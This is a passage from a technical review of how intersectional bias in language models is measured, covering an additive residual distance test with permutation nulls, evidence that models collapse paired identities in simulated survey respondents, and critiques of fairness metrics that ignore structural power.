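In the earlier example, a language model rates people on anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, being a woman adds three points of anxiety and being Muslim adds four points of depression. If these effects add, the straight-line distance between a Muslim woman's ratings and the Hindu man's is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. That is farther than a Hindu woman's (three points) or a Muslim man's (four), even though the effects don't interact.

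Rahul and colleagues use this example to criticize the single-attribute criterion, which many audits of language models apply. Under this criterion, a bias counts as intersectional when a combined group fares worse than each of its categories alone. Gupta and colleagues relied on it in their audit of explanations for students.

### Why the single-attribute criterion fails

Let *a* be the length of the larger separate effect, *b* the length of the smaller one, and θ the angle between them on a graph with one axis for each trait. If the effects add, the combined group's distance from the reference is

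√(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos θ)

This is greater than *a* whenever cos θ is greater than −*b*/(2*a*). The angle must be below 120° for two effects of equal length and below about 112° for lengths of 3 and 4, and in the example it is 90°. When an audit measures only one outcome, two penalties point in the same direction, so they always meet the criterion.

The criterion can also miss real interactions. Suppose being Muslim lowers the anxiety rating by four points instead of raising the depression rating. The additive prediction for a Muslim woman's anxiety is 3 − 4 = −1. If the model rates her at −3, her rating is two points below the prediction, but it is still closer to the reference than a Muslim man's rating of −4, so she does not meet the criterion.

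The effect of an interaction also depends on its direction. In the original example, a departure of 1.5 points in the same direction as the sum moves the Muslim woman from 5 to 6.5 points away from the Hindu man. A departure of the same size at a right angle to the sum moves her only to about 5.2.

Published results show both kinds of error. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, gave nine models 2,364 medical exam questions and added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. They describe the combined effects as non-additive. Their accuracy figures cover homosexual patients who are Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or 27 cases across the nine models. Accuracy fell by more than it did for either description alone in 15 cases, but by more than the sum of the two separate effects in only eight.

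The largest departure from the additive prediction was in the opposite direction. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.2 points of accuracy when the patient was homosexual and 2.1 when the patient was Muslim, but only 2.7 when the patient was both. That loss is 6.6 points smaller than the sum, and the single-attribute criterion does not count it. The sums may somewhat overstate the expected loss, however. Describing the patient as heterosexual also lowered accuracy in eight of the nine models, so any extra sentence may lower accuracy, and a sum counts that effect twice.

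Some audits use a looser criterion and test only whether adding a second category increases the harm. *ABLEIST* (2025), which examines hiring conversations written by language models, reports that harms such as tokenism rose by 10–51% when disabled candidates also had a marginalized gender and caste. Separate, additive effects of gender and caste would also produce an increase.

### The additive residual distance

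Rahul and colleagues propose a replacement called Addis and apply it to IndiPersona, a set of 10,000 personas they generated from templates. Each persona describes an Indian person's gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. In one scene, a woman waits for a ferry, and appearances and conversation at the landing reveal her other five attributes. A model reads the scene and rates her on 82 statements, one at a time, such as whether she is "the life of the party". The statements come from five questionnaires on personality, anxiety and depression. The researchers analyze either the 82 ratings or nine scores that summarize them.

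They assigned the attributes independently, except that a persona's religion had to be one in which its caste occurs. In a real population, caste and class are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. The personas therefore show how a model treats each combination of labels, but not how its biases would affect the people of India.

The test begins with a regression that predicts each persona's answers by adding one effect per attribute:

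predicted answers = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

The regression has no interaction terms, so any effect of two categories beyond the sum of their separate effects stays in the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted answers. The regression has to include all six attributes. If the Muslim women happened to be poorer than the other personas, an effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a regression on religion and gender alone.

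The researchers then average the residuals of everyone in a combined group, question by question. The length of the resulting vector is the additive residual distance. Apart from noise, the distance is zero when the group matches the additive prediction exactly, and departures of the same size count equally whatever their direction.

When there are two categories with two values each and all groups are the same size, each group's distance from its additive prediction is a quarter of the interaction contrast. This is why all four groups were five points from their predictions in the earlier example, even though employers penalized only Black women. An interaction caused by the treatment of one group can therefore make several groups look unusual.

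### Separating interactions from chance

A group's distance will rarely be exactly zero, so the researchers need to know how large it can get by chance. Auditors often estimate this by shuffling the identity labels among the personas many times and recalculating the distance each time. But shuffling breaks every link between identity and the answers, including the main effects. The real data then look unusual by comparison if identity has any effect, even a purely additive one.

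Statisticians have long known about this problem. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that researchers cannot test an interaction by freely shuffling data that also contain main effects, because the observations are not interchangeable. *Permutation tests for experimental data* calls simple reordering "generally indefensible" when other variables affect the outcome, and notes that no alternative is generally accepted.

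The Freedman–Lane procedure was one of the two methods that did best in Winkler and colleagues' simulations. It keeps the part of each observation that the main effects predict, rearranges only the residuals, adds the two parts back together and repeats the analysis. The artificial datasets this produces, together called a Freedman–Lane null, have the original main effects but no interaction.

Rahul and colleagues use a version that randomly flips the sign of each persona's residuals. If 100 personas in a group all have residuals near +2, about half change to about −2 and the group's average falls to roughly zero. This works if the residuals of different personas are independent and as likely to be positive as negative.

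They make 2,000 of these datasets. Small groups have larger distances by chance, so the researchers put all groups on a common scale:

*z* = (group's distance − its average distance under the null) / standard deviation of that distance

The researchers test 738 combined groups, each defined by two attributes and containing at least 50 personas. To limit the chance of any false alarm across these groups to 5%, they record the highest *z* in each artificial dataset and flag a real group only if its *z* exceeds 95% of those maxima. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this rule accounts for the overlap between groups.

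### Tests on data with known interactions

The interactions in a language model's answers aren't known in advance, so Rahul and colleagues built a benchmark with known interactions. They started from the real answers of three models, kept the average effect of every category and removed the interactions. Every flag in the 150 datasets made this way is therefore a false alarm. In other versions, they planted interactions by shifting the answers for a few combined groups. The table gives results for the nine summary scores when the planted shifts are as large as the typical residual.

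| Test | Datasets with a false alarm | False alarms per dataset | Planted interactions found | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion, shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 6% |
| Single-attribute criterion, Freedman–Lane null | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 99% |
| Addis | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 99% |

The null that keeps main effects stops the old criterion from raising false alarms, but the criterion then misses most of the interactions. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison on planted interactions somewhat favors Addis, because they copied the planted pattern from groups that Addis had flagged in real answers.

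A better comparison adds an interaction of the same size to the same group in two different directions. When a shift of 0.8 standard deviations was along the sum of the two effects, the repaired criterion detected 93% of the interactions and Addis detected 90%. When the shift was at a right angle to that sum, the repaired criterion detected 35% and Addis detected 97%. Only the direction changed, so this result supports the geometric argument.

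Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so the next table compares methods on rounded answers, with planted shifts twice as large. It includes MAIHDA, the model from health research, and PERMANOVA, a permutation test for several outcomes at once. Both methods are slow, so the researchers ran them on only 30 datasets.

| Method | Datasets with a false alarm | Planted interactions found | Correct flags |
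|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 20.0% | 78.1% | 72% |
| Separate regression for each question, robust errors | 99.3% | 58.8% | 20% |
| Separate regression for each question, standard errors as published | 100% | 85.9% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | 96.7% | 76.0% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA | 73.3% | 72.7% | 2% |
| Single-attribute criterion, Freedman–Lane null | 5.3% | 69.2% | 98% |

Addis does much better than the other published methods here, but its false alarm rate is four times the intended 5%. That rate excludes flags in the few groups where rounding alone creates an interaction large enough to detect. Including them raises the rate to 40%, which the researchers' preregistered definition would also give. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, the rate returned to about 5%. The extra flags therefore come from interactions in the recorded answers, though not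 necessarily in the model's underlying ratings.

On rounded answers, the repaired single-attribute criterion found nearly as many of these very large interactions as Addis did, and it was almost always right when it flagged a group. But when the shifts were half as large, it found only 5.2% of the interactions, compared with 29.5% for Addis.

On unrounded summary scores, ordinary regression with robust errors had a false alarm rate of 9.3% and detected 75.6% of the planted interactions, both close to the rates for Addis. When the whole interaction was in one of the 82 questions, regression detected 97.1% and Addis 53.1%, because a distance over all the questions dilutes a change in one. About half of the regression's flags in that test were wrong, though. An auditor who cares about a single outcome, such as a hiring score, therefore needs an additive prediction but gains little from the new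 distance.

### Interactions in 13 open models

Rahul and colleagues tested 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families. On the nine summary scores, Addis flagged an average of 22 of the 738 groups, or 3.0%. The single-attribute criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine groups per model appeared on both lists. On the 82 separate answers, Addis flagged 55 groups, or 7.5%. Results were similar for the larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for which Addis flagged 11 groups on the summary scores and 56 on the separate answers.

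Before any significance test, between 75% and 83% of the groups in the real answers were farther from the average persona than either of their categories. In artificial data with no interactions, the figure was 75.5%. A group's being farther from the average than both of its categories is therefore almost no evidence of an interaction.

The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest of any pairing in every model on the summary scores. The 12 groups in this pairing made up less than 2% of the groups tested but received a third of all flags. Scores for transgender people described as queer and transgender people described as heterosexual departed from the sum in all 13 models, and scores for queer men did so in 12. These three results overlap. When the researchers added a term for queer transgender personas to the regression, the result for queer men remained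 significant in only four of the 12 models.

The models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than predicted by adding the separate effects of the two labels. Rahul and colleagues did not test why. "Queer" can refer to gender as well as sexuality, so the labels may partly overlap in meaning, which could make their combined effect smaller than the sum. The differences from the prediction on individual traits are small. A typical model rated these personas 0.28 points less anxious than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21.

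### Changing two labels at a time

The main audit had little statistical power to study caste and class together. IndiPersona has 31 caste and community labels and six classes, which gives 186 combinations with about 54 personas each on average. The researchers could not test 47 of these combinations because they had fewer than the minimum of 50 personas.

They therefore used counterfactual prompts, which repeat a prompt with only the identity labels changed. Each persona appears in four versions: the original, one with the first label changed, one with the second changed, and one with both changed. The interaction contrast compares these four versions of the same person in the same scene, so only the two labels can explain it.

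| Labels changed | Median size of the contrast | Models in which it clearly exceeds the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class (reference) | 0.47 | – |

The first row confirms the main result of the audit, and the third suggests that this result depends on the transgender label in particular. The second row is a new finding. Models generally rated poor working-class Dalits as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the sum of the two changes predicts. For anxiety and depression, the direction of the difference varied between models.

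The reference may be too easy to exceed because it uses two small changes between neighboring categories. Going from a rich Brahmin to a poor Dalit moves the ratings much more, and large movements push more answers across a rounding boundary, which could produce a larger contrast even if the underlying effects are additive. The researchers checked this only for the gender and orientation groups, using a statistical model designed for ordered answers, and found a contrast in the same direction as before. Rounding could therefore still explain some of the caste result.

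### How stable the findings are

Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit with five models and 5,000 new personas, and about half of the flagged groups reappeared. Some groups would be expected to drop out because the new sample was half as large. All three main gender and orientation groups reappeared in every model when the researchers used the 82 separate answers. A single weak flag therefore deserves much less trust than a pattern across related groups.

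The test is less reliable at showing the direction of an interaction than at showing which attributes interact. The researchers reworded every prompt in two ways for 12 models. With the original wording, seven models gave queer transgender personas less anxiety than the additive prediction. That number fell to five with the first rewording and one with the second, although gender identity and orientation still interacted in ten and eight models, respectively. An auditor who used different wording could therefore find the same interaction but reach a different conclusion about whom it favors.

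The researchers wanted data on every combination, so some personas are also contradictory, such as men described as lesbian. Addis flagged these men in 11 of the 13 models on the separate answers, but the models may simply have reacted to a confusing description. The three main groups don't have this problem. The summary scores vary in quality. In most models, for example, the answers to the ten questions on openness agreed poorly with one another, so a departure on that score is hard to interpret.

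Two other studies compare models with an additive prediction and find similarly mixed results. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) put hints of identity into conversations that ended with a request for movie recommendations. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black instead of white raised the share of racially stereotyped movies by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 points when they suggested a man. Across all five models, only 12 such contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

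Yan and colleagues also report that two identities together changed the recommendations by 28–38% less than the sum of their separate changes. But they measured each change as a distance, which cannot be negative. Any hint may alter the list a little, whatever identity it suggests, and adding the two separate distances counts that small change twice. Part of the shortfall could therefore come from how they measured change.

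The other study, *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), found an interaction between race and sex in Claude but a nearly additive pattern in GPT-4o. Claude judged white speakers to be more malicious than Black speakers by 18.0 points among men and 11.3 among women, a contrast of 6.7. The paper also treats harsher judgments of wealthy women than of non-wealthy men as evidence of non-additive effects, but additive effects would produce the same ranking if wealth had a larger effect than sex.

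### Interactions that are not harms

Addis measures departures from an additive prediction, whether or not they harm anyone. A model that rates queer transgender people as unusually extraverted has stereotyped them, but the rating alone does not deprive them of a job or a diagnosis. Rahul and colleagues recommend studying the groups that Addis flags more closely and judging harm separately.

The test can also pass a system that does serious harm. The system in the earlier example, which approved 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women, has an additive residual distance of zero for every group.

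## Whether language models use both identities in a prompt

A model's answers can also match the additive prediction because the model ignored part of the description. If it treats Black women exactly like white women and Black men exactly like white men, race has no effect that could interact with sex. The model may be free of racial bias on this task, or it may have overlooked the word "Black".

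Rennard and Xypolopoulos studied this problem in synthetic respondents, language models that answer survey questions in the role of a described person. Researchers want them most for small groups. One wave of a large Pew Research Center panel contains only about thirty Black Republicans, while a model can cheaply imitate a thousand.

### Using a model's errors as tracers

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, each with 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions. They asked eight models to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the answers to each question. The prompts stated one, two or three identities, drawn from age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. The real answers came from every group defined by these identities that had at least 20 survey respondents. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were tested on only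 two waves.

The method relies on a model's errors about each identity. Suppose a model overestimates how many Black respondents agree with a statement and how many Republicans are unsure about it. Its error for Black Republicans then indicates which identities it used.

| Error in percentage points | Agree | Unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Republicans | 0 | +6 | −6 |
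| Black Republicans, if the model uses both identities | +6 | +6 | −12 |
| Black Republicans, if it uses only party | 0 | +6 | −6 |

For every pair of identities and every question, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the direction of the error for the pair was closer to the sum of the two single-identity errors or to one of them alone. A single-identity error was closer in 75.3% to 81.2% of cases, depending on the model.

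These percentages have no obvious chance level. Two single errors compete against one sum, and when both single errors point in nearly the same direction, random variation decides the winner. The researchers therefore ran the same contest on artificial pairs, which they built from GPT-4o-mini's single errors and the noise in its repeated runs. When the pair's error really was the sum, a single error still won 40.3% of the time. When the pair's error was just one of the single errors, a single error won 84.3% of the time, not 100%. GPT-4o-mini's real rate was 78.4%, which gives

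(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

on a scale where 0 means full use of both identities and 1 means use of only one. With each model's own noise, the scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. Rennard and Xypolopoulos call this pattern collapse. With three identities, the full sum won only 7.8% to 10.0% of contests. It would have won about 67% if the models had used all three, and about 7% if they had collapsed completely.

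### How strong the evidence for collapse is

A model's errors about different groups have a lot in common. GPT-4o-mini, for example, assigns 5.1% of average Americans to "refused", compared with 0.7% in the real survey. A general error like this is part of the error for each single identity, so adding those two errors counts it twice. The sum is then a poor prediction even for a model that uses both identities. When the researchers subtracted the extra copy, the scores were still between 0.80 and 0.95.

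The shared error is a bigger problem for another of their results. They estimated how much weight each identity in a pair carries, and found about 0.95 for each among real people. For the models, the two weights added up to only about 1, most of it on one identity, which they interpret as a budget of one identity. But they calculated the human weights from shifts in opinion and the model weights from errors. If a model made the same error about everyone and no other errors, its errors for Black respondents, Republicans and Black Republicans would be identical. The weights would then add up to 1 even though the model had used both identities perfectly.

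A better comparison uses shifts in both cases, where a shift is the difference between a group's answers and the average American's. This cancels out any error a model makes about everyone. On this test, the sum won 9.3% of contests for GPT-4o-mini, compared with the 29.7% it would have won for a perfectly additive model with the same noise. Among real respondents, the sum won 44.4%, close to the 49.3% expected from perfect addition in samples of that size.

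GPT-4o-mini therefore falls well short of combining identities the way real groups do. But the contest cannot distinguish a model that ignores the second identity from one that gives it very little weight. It also has no category for a true interaction, so if a model had a stereotype specific to Black Republicans, the contest would still assign its error to whichever prediction was closer.

### Real opinions are close to additive

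In groups with at least 100 human respondents, the opinions of people with two identities differed from the average in nearly the direction predicted by adding the separate shifts for each identity. The difference was about as large as the sum, if anything slightly smaller. Departures from the sum in random directions would have made the combined shifts larger on average, so large interactions are unlikely in most groups. An average over 236,752 comparisons could still hide a few groups with large interactions.

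Additivity describes how identities combine, not how much a group differs from everyone else. After correction for sampling noise, the squared distance between a group's answers and the average rose from 0.0082 with one identity to 0.0147 with two and 0.0204 with three. This is a 2.5-fold increase, or about 1.6-fold in ordinary distance. Adding the identities' separate effects can produce such growth. For example, two equal shifts at right angles together give twice the squared distance of either one alone.

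These results agree with the additive findings in health research, but they cover only Americans' answers to fixed questions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos write that their test "neither captures nor contradicts the structural and experiential account of intersectionality". The effects of race and gender on Black women's political opinions could be additive even if an employer's layoff rule harmed them specifically as Black women.

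### Which identity the models drop

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also compared the identity each model kept with the one that shifted real opinions more. The two matched in 53.3% to 57.9% of cases, only three to seven points better than chance. Models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its influence on real opinions warranted, religion 5.0 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. Race did no better in the survey wave about racial issues.

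Part of this gap arises because the models choose almost at random between the two identities. If race matters more than the other identity in 60% of cases and a model keeps it in 50%, the shortfall is ten points even if the model doesn't tend to avoid race. However, a separate comparison based only on shifts in the models' own answers suggests that they do tend to avoid it. In that comparison, race outweighed the other identity in 39% of its pairings and religion did so in 35%, and every other category outweighed both on average.

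Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, did not help, and its collapse rate stayed at about 79%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning step by step raised the rate from 79.7% to 85.5%. Llama-3.1-8B already neglected race before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that training probably did not cause the neglect.

A model may represent an identity internally without using it in its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined Mistral-7B, one of the eight models above. In some of its components, the distances between groups partly matched how far apart those groups' real opinions were. But replacing another group's identity in the prompt with the correct one reduced the total error in the model's answers by less than 2%. The internal match was weakest for combinations of race and religion, so for those the model may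 lack the information as well as fail to use it.

When prompts include values as well as demographic labels, models may rely on whichever detail most resembles the question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) asked models about personal responsibility for climate change. A persona's stated concern for nature accounted for 62.4% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. Among people, such concern accounted for only 24.9%, and country mattered most.

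Collapse currently reduces accuracy only slightly, because the models are already wrong about single identities. To match a real two-identity group, about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's imaginary respondents would have to change their answers. That share is about 25% if the model's own single-identity predictions are added instead, and about 11% if the real survey results for the two identities are added and the sum is checked on different respondents. A researcher who has those survey results can therefore estimate a small group's opinions better without the model.

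Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, likewise found that longer descriptions did not help. They had five models predict how people would rate texts for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. Where demographic details improved agreement with human raters, agreement usually peaked at one to three attributes. They compared the best result at each length, and eight attributes allow 28 pairs but only one full set, so selection could explain part of the drop with more attributes.

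### Flattened and misportrayed groups

A model's answers may not resemble what members of a group would say, even when the group's label affects them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities that included Black women and white men. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

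For several groups, the models sounded more like the imitators than like members of the group. When the question was what it is like to live in America as a member of the group, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that text naming an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members. Using names such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt often brought the models' answers closer to what Black men and women said about themselves than using explicit labels did.

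The models also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. Wang and colleagues call this flattening and warn that it hides differences within a group, such as those between Black and white women. The models date from 2023, but *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) also reports that simulated people with fixed profiles vary too little within groups and too much between them.

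Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opposite within groups, with GPT-4o-mini's imaginary respondents spread more evenly over the answers than real people were. The difference probably comes from the task. Wang and colleagues collected 100 separate answers for each identity, and a model that gives its most likely answer each time will repeat itself. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked for a whole distribution at once, so a model could give every option a share.

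### How an ignored label distorts a bias audit

Suppose a model rates a job applicant at 55 when the prompt doesn't include race or sex. The rating is 60 if the prompt includes only "white" or only "man", and 50 if it includes only "Black" or only "woman". The table shows possible ratings when the prompt includes both race and sex.

| What the model uses | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman | Contrast |
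|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 65 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Race only | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The less favorable label | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +10 |
| "White" if it appears, otherwise sex | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

A model that always uses race alone has an interaction contrast of zero, and the audit would also find no sex bias. In the third row, a second disadvantage seems to add no harm, as if two stereotypes had partly offset each other. In the last row, the model seems to penalize only Black women for the combination of race and sex, but it ignored their race and rated them lower because they were women. It didn't lower white women's ratings because it used "white" instead of their sex. The unequal ratings are real in every row, but the contrast would mislead an auditor about their cause.

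Auditors should therefore confirm that each label changes the output within the combined prompt. Testing "Black" and "woman" separately is not enough, because in this example each label changes the rating when used alone. Changing one label at a time while keeping the other fixed would show that sex makes no difference in the second row and matters only among Black applicants in the last.

The last row would look the same if the model were really biased against Black women only, so the auditor also needs a question whose answer should depend on the label. The simplest is to ask the model for the person's race and sex. This check matters even more when a label has no effect on the decision, because a fair employer would ignore the label too.

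Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models identified a user's race from the prompt. Their paper, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. When the prompt said that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 identified the user's race 99.3% of the time, but OLMo-2 did so only 65.1% of the time. With names typical of Black Americans, GPT-5.2's rate fell to between 8.6% and 35.6%, depending on the list of names. An audit that relies on names could find no interaction between race and another identity because the model rarely connected the names with race.

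A model can also fail to infer a user's identity from a cue that still changes its answers. OLMo-2 never identified users as Black from African American English, yet that dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. An auditor should therefore measure both what a model infers and how its answers change, and repeat the check for each model and wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that, in all six models tested, old measurements of how identities affect answers predicted the answers to a reworded prompt less well than fresh measurements did.

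### From simulated opinions to decisions about people

A model whose answers collapse in simulated surveys may still use an applicant's race or sex when it makes a decision. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the effect of an identity label depends on the task. When the researchers told models to answer exam questions as a person of a given sex, ethnicity or migrant status, 5 of 720 comparisons between identities were statistically significant. When a user with one of those identities asked what salary to request, 111 of 400 were. Salary advice leaves more room for stereotypes because, unlike an exam question, it has no single correct answer.

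Models respond to both identities in some decision tasks, as GPT-3.5 did in the résumé audit by An and colleagues. When models attributed traits to people, Rahul and colleagues found interactions in only a small share of groups. Interactions should have been more common if the models had switched between labels from one persona to the next, as in the last two rows of the table. However, a model that consistently ignored caste would have produced no interactions with caste.

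Researchers also can't apply the tracer method directly to hiring or lending. The method compares the directions of errors, and a decision with only two outcomes, such as approval and refusal, allows errors in only two directions, up or down. If the errors from each label alone have the same sign, their sum has that sign too, so direction can't distinguish them. Auditors instead have to compare the sizes of the effects, using prompts with neither label, each label alone and both together.

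## What outcome measurements leave out

Even an audit with all four kinds of prompt covers only the outcome that the auditor records, such as a score or an approval. Many scholars of intersectionality object that such an audit misses their main subject, how institutions use power. Dividing the data into more groups shows who is harmed, but not which rules and decisions cause the harm. Ulnicane (2024) examined four high-profile reports on intersectionality in AI. The reports attribute biased products to a workforce dominated by white men, and they recommend changes in culture and power as well as in the makeup of the workforce.

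### Whether AI fairness papers discuss power

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers found by searching for "intersectionality machine learning". They took six core ideas of intersectionality from a book by Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge and wrote three or four questions about each. A paper got credit for an idea if it answered at least one of that idea's questions, even implicitly.

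| Idea | Papers credited | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% | Do the authors consider combined categories? |
| Social inequality | 83% | Do they acknowledge what their work implies for inequality? |
| Social justice | 83% | Do they state a commitment to social justice? |
| Relationality | 60% | Do they discuss relationships between groups or structures? |
| Social context | 57% | Do they name their own social context? |
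| Social power | 53% | Do they mention power? |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that most of the papers reduce intersectionality to equalizing a metric across subgroups. Their percentages probably understate the problem, because a paper could get credit for power just by mentioning it. They note that the paper by Foulds and colleagues on differential fairness mentions power only in its abstract. Almost any paper on combined groups would get credit for complexity. When Ovalle and colleagues required answers to three questions, the share of papers credited with relationality fell from 60% to 7%.

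Three people coded 11 of the papers and agreed on 83% of their judgments on average. Some of the other 19 papers may have had only one coder. The review also covers what researchers wrote, not whether their measurements were useful.

Ovalle and colleagues also object to some of the tasks researchers choose. Foulds and colleagues tested their pooled model on COMPAS, the program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Ovalle and colleagues argue that such predictions support a system of selective policing and punishment, even when error rates are equal. A fairness metric cannot address this objection because it only compares predictions, and the objection is to making them at all.

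### Kong's case against equal rates

In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) criticizes the view that a system is fair if all combined groups have roughly the same rate of some outcome. Kong argues that this view focuses on combinations of categories, such as race and gender, and neglects combinations of oppression, such as racism and sexism. In face recognition, for example, the high error rates for darker-skinned women may come from training photographs that mostly show white people and men. Kong connects this imbalance to technology companies that employ few Black women, and to badly paid workers who collect the images and have little say over their instructions. Equalizing the error rates would change none of this, so Kong calls it "a band-aid solution". Parts of this explanation are conjecture, though, and someone would have to measure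 the error rates again to test whether better photographs would close the gap.

Kong also sees a dilemma in the choice of groups. Dividing people by every possible attribute leaves many groups with no members, but researchers who stop earlier have to decide which groups deserve protection. Kong thinks any such decision can be accused of fairness gerrymandering. Kearns and colleagues consider only groups large enough to study, but Kong replies that a group may be rare in the data because of the oppression it suffers.

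This dilemma is less severe than it looks, because an auditor can have good reasons for choosing a group, such as complaints from its members or a history of exclusion. But the people who design the test usually make the choice, and the groups they leave out may have no say. New York City lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. BBQ combines race with gender and with socioeconomic status, but not with disability or religion. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* found only five papers that examine how gender interacts with another category.

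Kong's third argument is that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy. If the program admits a third of each group, it will admit ten white men and one Black woman. Black people received 8.8% of all American doctorates but 1.1% of those in philosophy, according to figures Kong cites. Kong therefore argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the Black women.

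Someone who thinks admission should depend only on an applicant's qualifications will disagree, and no measurement can settle that dispute. But the shortage of Black philosophers can be measured. Admission rates don't show it because they cover only people who applied.

### Harms that the chosen outcome can miss

A description can score as positive and still stereotype a combined group. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people of various ethnicities and genders. On a positivity scale from −1 to 1, the descriptions averaged 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4, so an audit of tone alone would have found little wrong. Yet the models often described Black women as resilient. The paper cites research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. That research concerns women who live with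 the expectation, so it does not show that reading such descriptions causes the same harm.

Most of the audits in earlier sections named an identity in the prompt, so they could not show whom a model leaves out when nobody specifies one. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues analyzed 500,000 stories that five models wrote in 2023 about school, work and relationships in the United States. They inferred characters' races from first names, using records of 27 million Florida voters. In stories without a difference in power between characters, some groups appeared up to about a hundred times less often than their population share would predict. When a story paired a star student with a struggling one, minority characters tended to be the struggling student. Claude 2.0 made "Juan" the struggling student 1,380 times and the star student once. First names are an imperfect guide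 to race, but that cannot explain such a large difference for a single name.

A group's absence from model outputs can also look like progress against bias. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined imaginary workers that four models created for 41 occupations. Black workers were nearly absent from most occupations and appeared mainly in a few stereotyped ones. An auditor who checked only whether the models exaggerated existing racial differences between jobs could have concluded that they stereotyped Black workers less.

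Translation programs sometimes rule out one kind of same-sex couple but not another. The English sentence "The girl met with her partner" doesn't specify the partner's sex. In the Italian examples in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, DeepL and Google Translate both made the girl's partner male. DeepL also made a boy's partner male, while Google Translate made his partner female. Both programs therefore ruled out two women, but only Google Translate ruled out two men. These examples are single sentences, so they don't show how common the problem is.

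A form can also lack the category a person belongs to. Kong cites what happens when Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, goes through an airport body scanner. The operator has to press "male" or "female", and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as a possible risk either way. If the records contain only two genders, nobody can compare false alarms for nonbinary passengers with those for other passengers.

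The story audit in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) has the same problem. It counts an occupation as equal when 12 stories have a female character and 12 have a male one. If there are only 24 stories for each occupation, a perfect score requires that no nonbinary characters appear.

That audit also shows how a remedy can miss the people who need it. The gender gap in the stories was only about 2%, while the gaps by ethnicity and for combined groups exceeded 10%, so a correction for gender alone would have changed almost nothing. Similarly, the waiver for battered immigrants did little for wives who could not obtain the necessary documents.

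Another remedy, training with human feedback, changed how models describe a group without changing how they judge its members. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* compared the stereotypes that models express about African Americans with their reactions to text in African American English. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained this way, the stereotypes expressed were all positive, but the reactions to the dialect were all negative. An auditor who only asked the models about African Americans would have missed those negative reactions.

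### Comparing words for combined and single groups

Cheng and colleagues looked for stereotypes without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They had two models each write 90 personas for each of 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender, 2,700 in total. For a combined group such as Black women, they listed words that appeared significantly more often in that group's personas than in descriptions of white people, and also more often than in descriptions of men.

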